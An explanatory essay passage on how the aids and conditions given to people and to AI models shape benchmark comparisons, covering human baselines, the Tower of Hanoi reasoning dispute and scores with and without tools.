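The trial supports unaided exams, because the aided scores were misleading about what students could do alone. It doesn't refute Perkins, since a person-plus supporter could say that if students will always have a good assistant, the practice scores are the ones that matter and the exam measures an ability they will seldom need. But later lessons in school mathematics depend on earlier skills. A pupil who has never learned to rearrange an equation will struggle to follow a later lesson that requires it, or to judge whether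 the assistant's answer makes sense.

The trial's exam came right after the practice, and four sessions are too few to show what happens over a whole year. Over that time, students might learn to use the assistant better, or they might fall further behind as each topic builds on the last. The results also concern AI help during practice, so they don't show that allowing it during an exam would reduce learning.

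Students were poor judges of the effect. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam than the control group, so a teacher would not have discovered the problem by asking them whether the program was helping.

A course grade alone can't show how much students learned, because it usually combines exams with coursework, and students may have help with some of that work. The exam in the Turkish trial separated what students could do alone from what they could do with help. A university that gives some of its classes an AI tutor could do the same by setting a short unaided exam in every class, including those without the tutor.

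## Rules for the people whom AI models are compared with

AI researchers call people's scores on an AI benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing models) a human baseline. Whether a model is above or below human level depends on what the researchers let the people use. In the memory experiment by Chiappe and colleagues, students got 1% of ten-letter lists right without paper and 68% with it. A model that got 40% right would be far above the first baseline but well below the second.

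The comparison also depends on how the model takes the test. A person who hears a string of digits has to remember them. A language model usually gets the digits as text in its prompt, and it can refer back to the whole prompt while writing each word of its answer. This is more like a person reading the digits off a card, so even a perfect score would not show that the model has a better working memory than people.

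### Four benchmarks with different rules

Four benchmarks from 2026 show how much the rules vary. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) consists of puzzles about cubes and grids. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wide range of mental abilities, such as knowing the limits of your own knowledge and working out what other people believe. *Seek-and-Solve* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about photographs of everyday scenes, including questions about where they were taken. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) requires building a working AI agent for a business, such as one that checks suppliers' invoices.

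| Benchmark | People tested | Aids they could use | Aids they could not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateSight | 30 adults | Zooming in on the image | Calculators, internet search, AI, scratch drawings, other people |
| AwarenessBench | 36 school pupils, doctoral students and engineers | Pen, paper, calculator, translation software | AI, searching for answers, other people |
| Seek-and-Solve | 6 undergraduates | Limited text searches for facts | Language models, reverse image search |
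| AppSci-Bench | 2 people per task | Claude Code, an AI coding assistant | The benchmark's own code and data |

Some of these differences make sense because the benchmarks measure different things. A sketch would make a puzzle about folding a cube much easier, so Lin had good reason to forbid it. In one test in *AwarenessBench*, people see a very hard science question and then say whether they think they can answer it. The score depends on whether this judgement is right, and people would still have to make it themselves if they had a calculator.

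In *AwarenessBench*, the best of 18 models scored 66.8 out of 100, while the engineers, the highest-scoring of the three human groups, averaged 66.7. Li and colleagues conclude that the best model surpasses human averages, but a different rule about calculators or dictionaries could easily have moved the engineers' average by more than 0.1 points. The comparison is also between the best model and the average of 12 engineers, some of whom presumably scored higher than the model.

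In *Seek-and-Solve*, Li and colleagues let people search the web for specific facts, such as the location of a landmark they had recognised, but not for the solution itself. This rule is hard to follow exactly, since search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results. It also matters a great deal for questions that ask for the country and region where a photograph was taken. People got 19% of these right, compared with 41.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the photographs came from the internet or existing collections, so people would probably have done much better with a reverse image search. The 19% is a reasonable estimate of how well students recognise places by sight, but not of how well they could find out where a photograph was taken if they could search freely.

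People did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on spatial questions, by 71% to 61%, but worse on everyday and scientific reasoning. The overall human score of 45.5% is the plain average of the four categories, whereas the models' overall scores give more weight to categories with more questions. Weighting the human scores the same way lowers the average to about 43.5%. Qwen3-VL scored 44.6%, which is below the published human score but above the adjusted one. The researchers had also discarded every question that three other models all answered correctly, which probably made the test harder for models than for people.

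### People with time against models without it

*StateSight* has three kinds of puzzle. In the first, the solver sees six connected squares that fold into a cube and works out which face ends up opposite a highlighted one. In the second, the solver counts the blocks in a stack, including those hidden from view. In the third, the solver counts the separate gray regions in a 10-by-10 grid, where squares that touch only at a corner don't count as connected.

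Lin gave each person 20 puzzles of each kind, and gave 300 of each kind to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test with 30 puzzles of each kind, the models also had to give a derivation and an explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Puzzle | People | GPT-5.5, answer only | Claude Sonnet 5, answer only | GPT-5.5, with derivation | Claude Sonnet 5, with derivation |
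|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded cubes | 80.8 | 59.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |
| Stacked blocks | 68.8 | 33.3 | 18.7 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| Gray regions | 64.3 | 28.3 | 7.3 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

People beat both models on every kind of puzzle. Lin calls the conditions comparable because people and models both gave only an answer. People couldn't draw or write down their working, but they had no time limit, so someone could spend five minutes tracing the gray regions one by one. The models had to name a number almost at once, because Lin switched reasoning off and limited GPT-5.5 to 128 tokens of output (roughly a hundred words) and Claude Sonnet 5 to 64.

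The derivations don't show whether more time would have helped. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with them, while Claude Sonnet 5 did better on two kinds of puzzle. But with only 30 puzzles, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and Lin warns against reading the changes as effects of the prompt. Lin's description also lists the answer before the derivation, and if the models wrote them in that order, the derivation couldn't have helped them reach the answer.

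Lin's error analysis gives some reason to think that the models didn't just lack time. Of the 180 responses with derivations, 72 reconstructed the picture incorrectly and 41 had faulty reasoning. A model that has misread the grid will probably miscount the regions however long it thinks. But Lin gave GPT-5.5 the images at a low-detail setting, while people could zoom in, so the setting may have caused some of the misreading.

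The difference in the number of puzzles is a smaller problem than it seems, because an unlucky selection of puzzles can't explain the gap between people and models. Lin sorted the 60 puzzles that people had attempted by difficulty and recorded how many of the two models solved each. On the 19 puzzles that at least 80% of people got right, the models gave 22 correct answers out of 38. On the 22 puzzles that fewer than 70% of people got right, they gave 8 out of 44. Even if both models had solved all of the remaining 19, they would have averaged 57% on the 60 puzzles, compared with 71% for people.

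On the benchmark, people with unlimited time did better than two models that had to answer immediately. To find out whether people are better at these puzzles in general, Lin would also need to run the models on all the puzzles with reasoning switched on and the images at full detail. Testing some people with paper or a strict time limit would also help.

### Finding an equivalent for each aid

To treat people and models alike, a researcher needs to know which human aid corresponds to which condition for a model, and the obvious pairs match only roughly.

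| Aid for a person | Nearest condition for a model | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Written reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer | A person without paper can still think for several minutes, while a model without written reasoning has to answer almost at once. Paper can also hold a drawing. |
| Calculator | Running code | A calculator does the sums that a person chooses. A program can carry out a whole method or try every possible answer. |
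| Library | Web search | A model has already learned much of what is in the library. A search may also turn up the answers to the test. |

Written reasoning gives a model both time to think and a record of what it has worked out, which people can have separately. Without it, a model has hardly any of either. The people in *StateSight* had time but no record, so neither setting would match their condition exactly. Written reasoning would have been a closer match if Lin had let people use paper. But someone folding a cube on paper could draw it, while a model that can write only text would have to describe each face in words.

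A calculator is almost useless for the puzzle about gray regions, which needs no arithmetic beyond counting, but a short program can solve it. The program starts from a gray square, marks every gray square connected to it, and repeats this until no unmarked gray squares are left. If the model has read the grid correctly, the program will always give the right number of regions. A person would need a computer and some programming skill to get the same help.

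Web search is the hardest tool to match between people and models. Without it, a person has only what they remember, while a model still has what it learned from an enormous amount of text. Giving people a library may therefore make a comparison on factual questions fairer, even if the model can't search. The better choice depends on whether the researcher wants to compare what people and models know or how well they reason from the same information.

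### How the comparison changes with each aid

In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), Budny, Ghods and colleagues tested vision-language models (VLMs), which can take both images and text. They tested the models under several conditions and compared the results from each condition with the same human scores. In three tasks, people and models picked the odd one out of six geometric figures, counted up to eight shapes, and decided whether two rotated letters were the same or mirror images.

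In the first condition, models were prompted to answer without any reasoning. In the second, the same models wrote out their reasoning first. The third used models trained to reason at length, including OpenAI's o3. In the fourth, o3 could also use tools to crop and rotate the images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the hardest versions of each task, which for the counting puzzles meant eight shapes.

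| Task | People | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Reasoning models | Image tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd figure out | 58 | 46 | 44 | 49 | 66 |
| Same or mirrored letter | 75 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 89 |
| Separate shapes, one colour | 97 | 59 | 71 | 79 | 100 |
| Separate shapes, different colours | 94 | 75 | 78 | 99 | 100 |
| Overlapping shapes, one colour | 74 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Overlapping shapes, different colours | 74 | 15 | 18 | 29 | 28 |

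Guessing gives 50% on the letter task. Models without tools did no better, however much they reasoned, but o3 with tools scored 89%, which was higher than people scored. A researcher who reported only one of these conditions could place models either far below human level or above it. The people had no equivalent tool, such as a printout they could turn round, which would have made the task easier for them too.

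The benefit of written reasoning depended on whether words could describe the image. When the shapes were separate and had different colours, a model could list them by colour, and the reasoning models got 99%. They got 9% when the shapes overlapped and had the same colour. Image tools helped no more than reasoning on the overlapping shapes, perhaps because cropping can't separate shapes that lie on top of each other. So a model with every aid switched on may still do worse than people.

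Budny and colleagues attribute these results to models' difficulty working through an image step by step. They found that models did worst on the puzzles that took people longest, with a correlation of −0.73 between people's response times and models' accuracy across 37 kinds of geometric figure. This fits the idea that people deal with harder images by taking more time, which Lin's participants could do and Lin's models could not.

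The last column needs some caution because it comes from a single model on 50 to 100 trials per task. The column for reasoning models is an average over three models, so some of the gain may come from differences between models rather than from tools. Budny and colleagues also told people to answer as quickly as they could, so the human scores might have been higher without time pressure. *StateSight* had the opposite problem, because only people had plenty of time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are more useful for comparing conditions than for judging what models can do now.

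### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can notice these mismatches only if researchers report the conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. Such tests often compare a model with human specialists, and an AI company may cite the results when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

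For a human baseline, the standard requires a report to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them. The report must also give the participants' scores and any important differences between their test and the model's. At a minimum, it must state how much time participants had and what resources they could use, such as the internet or software for biological design. For full credit, it must also explain how the researchers motivated participants and how long participants spent on a typical question.

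The standard includes an invented example to show how much detail to report. Fifteen experts have eight hours, molecular modelling software, and full internet access except for AI assistants. They earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus for high scores, and spend an average of 7.5 minutes on each question. These details let readers judge whether it is impressive for a model to beat the experts.

McCaslin and colleagues treat these conditions as a form of elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a person or model can give. If experts are badly paid or lack their usual software, the baseline will be too low, and the model will look more dangerous than it is in a safety report or more capable than it is in an advertisement. Under the standard, reports should give similar detail about the model, including any tools such as web search and, for full credit, limits on how much it can write.

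The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a researcher could get full credit for fully describing an unfair comparison. Such reporting is still useful because it lets readers decide how much the gap means. Lin's paper, for example, states that reasoning was off and that people had no time limit. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for chemistry and biology but think it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields. The questions about time and resources would need hardly any change for a puzzle benchmark.

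### When the people use AI too

The human baseline in *AppSci-Bench* includes help from an AI model. Srivastava and colleagues had two people attempt each of seven tasks, with about four hours for each and access to Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They compared the results with those of agents that Opus 4.8 had built on its own. They present this as a response to the shortage of baselines without AI, but people using Claude Code can't supply such a baseline.

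The comparison is closer to a test of what a person adds to the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with the assistant averaged 0.58 across the seven tasks, and the model alone averaged 0.54. Nearly all of the difference came from the invoice task, where people scored 0.99 and the model 0.72. Without that task, both averages are 0.51, though people did better on some tasks, such as compliance checks, and the model did better on others, such as making slides.

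People did ask better questions. Each task began with a vague request from a simulated customer, who gave details only when asked. People found out 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. But people used Claude Code, while the model used software the researchers had written, so some of the people's advantage may have come from Claude Code. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59% in Claude Code and 45% in the researchers' software when both included instructions to test and improve the agent. The model's averages, however, count only successful attempts, which makes it look more reliable than it was.

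An employer deciding whether to keep a person involved may find this kind of baseline more useful than an unaided one. Perkins would call it a test of the person-plus. It can't show whether Opus 4.8 builds agents better than a person could alone, because nobody in the experiment worked alone.

### Developers who won't work without AI

Finding people who will work without AI is becoming harder, at least in programming. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had been studying how much AI speeds up software developers, which requires them to do some tasks with AI and others without it. In an earlier experiment from 2025, AI slowed developers down, although they believed it had made them more productive (The Next Web, *Developers won’t work without AI anymore*).

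In February 2026, METR reported that its new experiment gave an unreliable picture of the effect of AI, mainly because significantly more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The Next Web describes this as a failure to repeat the study, although METR did collect data, and says that METR published a survey in May instead.

METR thinks that developers' refusals to take part probably make AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose four developers would each need ten hours for a set of tasks without AI, and nine, eight, five and four hours with it. AI saves them 35% of their time on average. If the two who benefit most refuse to take part, the average saving among the others is only 15%, so the researchers would underestimate the benefit even if they timed everyone perfectly.

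The same refusals could distort a human baseline, though it is harder to say in which direction. Developers who still agree to work without AI may be the best at it, which would make the baseline too high and the models look worse. Or they may be as out of practice as everyone else. Developers tested at home may also use AI secretly, as some participants in online studies do.

METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believes affected who took part. Higher pay might bring some of the developers back. But METR also reports that some developers now run several AI agents at once, so nobody can say exactly how long each task took, and higher pay would not fix that. The experiment measured how much AI speeds people up, so it is only indirect evidence about human baselines. But a benchmark with long programming tasks would have the same trouble recruiting, because giving up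 AI for several days of work is much harder than giving it up for 60 puzzles.

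## The Tower of Hanoi dispute over AI reasoning

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple reported that AI models fail completely at some simple puzzles once the puzzles get long enough. The models had to write out every move and could not run code. Critics replied that anybody with a computer would solve such a puzzle by writing a short program. Schools have had much the same argument over calculators. In both cases, whether to allow the tool depends on which ability the tester wants to measure.

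### The puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first peg and the largest disk at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 3, the shortest solution is:

1. Move disk 1 to peg 3.
2. Move disk 2 to peg 2.
3. Move disk 1 to peg 2.
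4. Move disk 3 to peg 3.
5. Move disk 1 to peg 1.
6. Move disk 2 to peg 3.
7. Move disk 1 to peg 3.

With three disks, the first three moves get the two smaller disks out of the way, the fourth moves the largest disk, and the last three put the smaller ones back on top of it. The same plan works for any number of disks, n. The solver moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the n − 1 disks onto it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2^n − 1. That makes 7 moves for three disks, 31 for five, 127 for seven, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The plan is no harder to understand with ten disks than with three, but there are far more chances to make a mistake.

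### Apple's experiment

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a single row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

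The researchers mainly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing versions that write long reasoning before they answer with versions that don't. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The instructions included the three-disk solution as an example and asked for a complete list of moves, which a simulator then checked. Unnecessary moves didn't matter, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

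With reasoning switched on, Claude solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time. The reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks and fell to about zero beyond that. On eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Most models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Near the size where their accuracy dropped, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more.

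Shojaee and colleagues then gave models the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi as pseudocode, a program written in plain language. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. This was surprising because following a procedure should take much less work than finding one. The researchers got a similar result on Checker Jumping, but that test is less convincing because its pseudocode tries one move after another and backs up at dead ends, so a model following it still has to search for the solution.

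### The first replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days and made three objections. "C. Opus" is Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and according to The Decoder, Alex Lawsen later said the paper was a joke filled with errors. Many people took it seriously, and one of its objections was correct.

That objection concerned River Crossing, which Shojaee and colleagues had tested with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. A boat that size can take at most five pairs across, so the models got zero on puzzles that were impossible to solve. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They say that larger ones need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle, and that the models had mostly failed at three pairs anyway.

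Opus and Lawsen also argued that the models had reached their token limit. Their calculation assumes that a model reprints the whole list of moves at every step, at five tokens per move. Eight disks would then take about 325,000 tokens, five times the limit. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, solved eight disks in 18.2% of its attempts, so the assumption must be wrong. If a model writes each move once, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take only about 41,000 tokens.

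The revised Apple paper drops all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and points out that models usually went wrong long before they reached the token limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports this. In its Tower of Hanoi test, models had 30,000 tokens and never ran out, and it concludes that the token limit was not the main problem.

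The third objection was that listing moves is the wrong test. Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They reported very high accuracy, with each answer under 5,000 tokens, but admitted they had run too few trials for a firm result. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blamed the experiment's set-up and called the collapse an "agentic gap".

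Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to study how models reason, and that working programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare the critics to a student who complains about doing integrals by hand when software can do them instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see what the student understands. Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher quoted by The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter and web search.

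The comparison with an exam is good but limited, because the teacher in the example wants to test understanding, and a list of 255 moves mostly tests care. A student who understands integration well would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 255 lines of algebra.

### Giving the models tools

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, July 2025) retested the puzzles with three kinds of help. In the first, the model wrote a Python program and a computer ran it. In the second, the model wrote a program and then had to work through it by itself. In the third, the model had a scratchpad where it could note the position of the disks and continue its answer over as many as five rounds. The table shows how many of R1's five attempts at the Tower of Hanoi were correct.

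| Condition | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Program worked through by the model | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Scratchpad | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Program run by a computer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The other three models also solved every case when a computer ran their programs, but unaided they solved none with more than seven disks. One of them, Qwen 3, could hardly manage five. Shojaee and colleagues had asked how a model that can't carry out steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. On this puzzle, at least, the models wrote working programs for steps they couldn't reliably carry out themselves.

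The scratchpad didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi, whereas paper helped students a great deal with long lists of letters. One likely reason is that a model that writes out its moves already has a written record, so a scratchpad adds little.

All four models failed every attempt at Checker Jumping, despite being able to run code. They failed even with three checkers of each colour, where a short program could search all 140 possible arrangements. Either the models wrote bad programs or something was wrong with the set-up. The River Crossing results are also suspect. Song and colleagues report that R1 solved puzzles with 7 to 13 pairs in four attempts out of five, but they also say they kept Apple's boat sizes, and those puzzles have no solution with a boat that holds three.

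Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation more directly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble from four disks upwards. The two copies made mostly legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

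On River Crossing, the same model did very well once the researchers left out the impossible puzzles. It reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which requires nearly 200 crossings but can be done by repeating a simple pattern in which two pairs go over and one comes back. The model had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. So a model doesn't fail just because the solution is long. In the Tower of Hanoi, every move depends on exactly where all the disks are, and a mistake about one disk can make all the later moves wrong.

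### Small errors over many moves

Much of the collapse may come from small errors adding up. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution with n disks is p raised to the power 2^n − 1. A solver who gets each move right 99% of the time solves five disks in 73% of attempts, seven in 28% and eight in 8%. With ten disks, the chance is about 1 in 29,000.

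R1 scored 18.2% on eight disks, as this model predicts for a solver who gets 99.3% of moves right. The same solver would finish nine disks only about 3% of the time, and R1 did collapse at nine. Only the number of moves has changed, though the drop looks like a sudden loss of ability.

Shojaee and colleagues dispute this kind of explanation. When they made R1 always choose the most likely next token, which removes the randomness from its answers, it still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. But a model can make mistakes without randomness, so accumulating errors could still explain the collapse. Their better evidence is that Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with ten. A constant error rate would not produce such a difference, so larger puzzles probably also made each move less reliable.

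Models also don't always detect their mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model attempting the puzzle with seven disks. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is illegal. It made more illegal moves and at move 63 output that all the disks were on the target peg, although seven disks need at least 127 moves.

If errors are the problem, catching them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed more than a million steps without a mistake. A puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. The system prompts a model for one move at a time, discards answers that show signs of error, and repeats the prompt until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes.

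Suppose each answer has a 99% chance of being right, mistakes are independent, and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. If the system chose each move by a lead of four votes, it would choose wrongly only about once in 100 million steps and would solve the 20-disk puzzle 99% of the time. One of its models working alone would nearly always fail at eight disks.

### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. These included the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. The models did well on small puzzles but abruptly worse on larger ones, with accuracy often falling by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

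Utsho and colleagues think sudden collapse shows that models rely on rules of thumb, because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. But they also give the formula for accumulating errors and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. The performance of a careful person who understood the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but made one slip in a hundred moves would collapse in the same way.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, puts the threshold for tasks that need an exact chain of steps at roughly 19 to 31 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage the 31 moves for five disks nearly every time, so the threshold varies with the task. Stronger models released since Utsho and colleagues ran their tests may well get further before they fail. But each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that has to list every move will still fail at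 some number of disks unless it is perfectly reliable or has some way of catching errors.

### Three different abilities

Much of the disagreement comes from using "reasoning" for three abilities: knowing the procedure, carrying it out reliably by hand, and solving the puzzle by any available means. School exams separate the first two when they give marks for the method as well as the answer.

| Test | What the model had to do | Ability it mainly measured |
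|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, standard version | Work out and list every move | Knowing and carrying out, mixed together |
| Shojaee and colleagues, procedure supplied | Follow the pseudocode | Carrying out |
| Opus and Lawsen | Write a program for 15 disks | Knowing |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | List a few moves at a time | Mostly carrying out |
| Song and colleagues, computer runs the program | Write a program that works | Solving by any means |

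Apple's result about carrying out the procedure has held up well. Several groups with different models found that performance collapsed at a similar puzzle size, even when the models had extra room to write. *LEAD* (2026) isolates this ability further by giving models the best strategy and forbidding tools. It also makes them write down the position after every move, so researchers can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

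The critics were right that failing to list the moves doesn't prove that a model lacks the procedure. The programs that models wrote are better evidence that they have it, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginners, so a model may have reproduced code from its training data. A small change in the rules would make a better test. If disks could move only between neighbouring pegs, moving three disks from one end peg to the other would take 26 moves instead of 7, and the usual program would make illegal moves.

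Which ability matters depends on the use. An engineer who needs the moves for a robot arm should let the model write a program. Apple's result is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a model can keep track of a long legal or medical case, for which no program exists, although a disk puzzle is only weak evidence about such cases.

### What a fair human comparison would need

Shojaee and colleagues didn't test any people, and neither did Song and colleagues or Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the Apple paper is damaging for language models, but in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He adds that this is why we invented computers and calculators. His claim about people's mistakes is a reasonable guess, but he gives no figures, and his remark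 about computers could just as easily support letting the model use one.

A fair comparison would have to give people paper, because models can refer back to the moves they have written, but it should not give them real pegs and disks. A person with the real puzzle can always see where the disks are and will usually notice a large disk sitting on a small one, while the models had to work out the position from their own list of moves.

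People would also need enough time. At five seconds a move, eight disks take 21 minutes and ten disks take 85. Kevin Bryan, an economist whom thezvi quotes in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, says that if he had five minutes for a problem that takes an hour with pen and paper, he would probably give an approximate answer. He thinks developers train models to do the same. If so, models' shorter reasoning on large puzzles may reflect limited effort as well as limited ability. Researchers would have to encourage both people and models to keep going, and pay the people enough to make it worthwhile.

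People and models would have to be scored equally strictly. Under Apple's rule, a person who wrote 254 correct moves and one illegal one would get zero, the same as someone who wrote nothing. Psychologists who use the puzzle have tended to look for the shortest solution, according to *The Tower of Hanoi and finite automata* (2009). Apple accepted any legal route, so existing human scores may not be comparable. Recording each person's and model's first wrong move would be more informative than pass or fail. A second version, in which the simulator rejects illegal moves and lets the solver try again, would also be worth running because it is closer to how people normally play.

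## One AI model tested with and without tools

On the Tower of Hanoi, models that failed at nine disks when they had to list the moves could handle 13 when they wrote programs for a computer to run. Testers also decide what to allow on other AI benchmarks, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model could write out its working and whether it could use tools.

Testers use three main conditions. In the first, the model must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. In the second, the no-tools condition, it can usually write as much reasoning as its token limit allows, but it can't run code, search the web or use other programs. In the third, it can both write out its reasoning and use tools. A no-tools score is therefore more like a score on an exam that allows scrap paper than a score on a mental arithmetic test.

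### Why writing the steps helps

A language model writes one token at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If it has to start with the answer, it must do most of the work before it writes anything. Writing out the steps first lets it do a little of the work for each token and refer back to earlier results.

In long multiplication, a person finds the thousands digit of 1,234 × 5,678 by adding four products of single digits (20, 18, 14 and 8) and the 6 carried from the hundreds column. The total is 66, so the digit is 6, with another 6 to carry. Anyone who loses track of a carry will probably get the later digits wrong too.

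The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes how Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues trained small models to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. With standard training, models with 2 to 12 layers all got less than 1% right. A model trained with written steps that the researchers gradually removed got 100% right. They could read running sums, like the 66 in the example, from this model's internal state, but not from that of a model with standard training.

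They then added a training objective that taught a two-layer model to keep track of the running sums. Its accuracy rose to 99%, still without written steps. So a model has to store intermediate results somewhere, and writing them down is one way to do that if it hasn't learned to store them internally.

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, each between written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) and immediate answers. The benefit of written reasoning depended heavily on the task. Scores rose by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

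The researchers also ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from items where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution from carrying it out, much as an exam that allows calculators separates choosing an operation from doing the arithmetic. Written reasoning helped mostly with carrying out the plan, but on these tasks models did even better when they wrote the plan in a formal language and gave it to a program that solves equations or logic problems.

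Reasoning before answering can also lower a model's score. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. In one, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden rule and had to decide whether a new string followed it too. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. The largest reported drop is 36.3 points, but it compares GPT-4o with a different model, o1-preview, so reasoning may not explain all of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning.

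Reasoning also harmed models when they had to recognise faces or learn categories with exceptions. It did not harm them on the other three tasks, even though deliberation harms people there. One of those tasks was choosing between options with many features. People may struggle with it because they can't keep all the features in mind, while a model can refer back to the list.

These results come from old models, and newer ones depend less on writing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts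 of text. Turning off written reasoning is therefore like taking away a student's scrap paper. The student can still do some of the work mentally, and a better student can do more.

### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects. The version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the test because models were already scoring above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. When Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%.

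In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, according to an announcement Anthropic made alongside *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That score alone doesn't show how much the tools contributed, but some other models have scores both with and without tools. A web page also called *Humanity's Last Exam* lists both scores for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists both for two DeepSeek models.

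| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of questions missed without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 37.8 | 51.5 | 13.7 | 22% |

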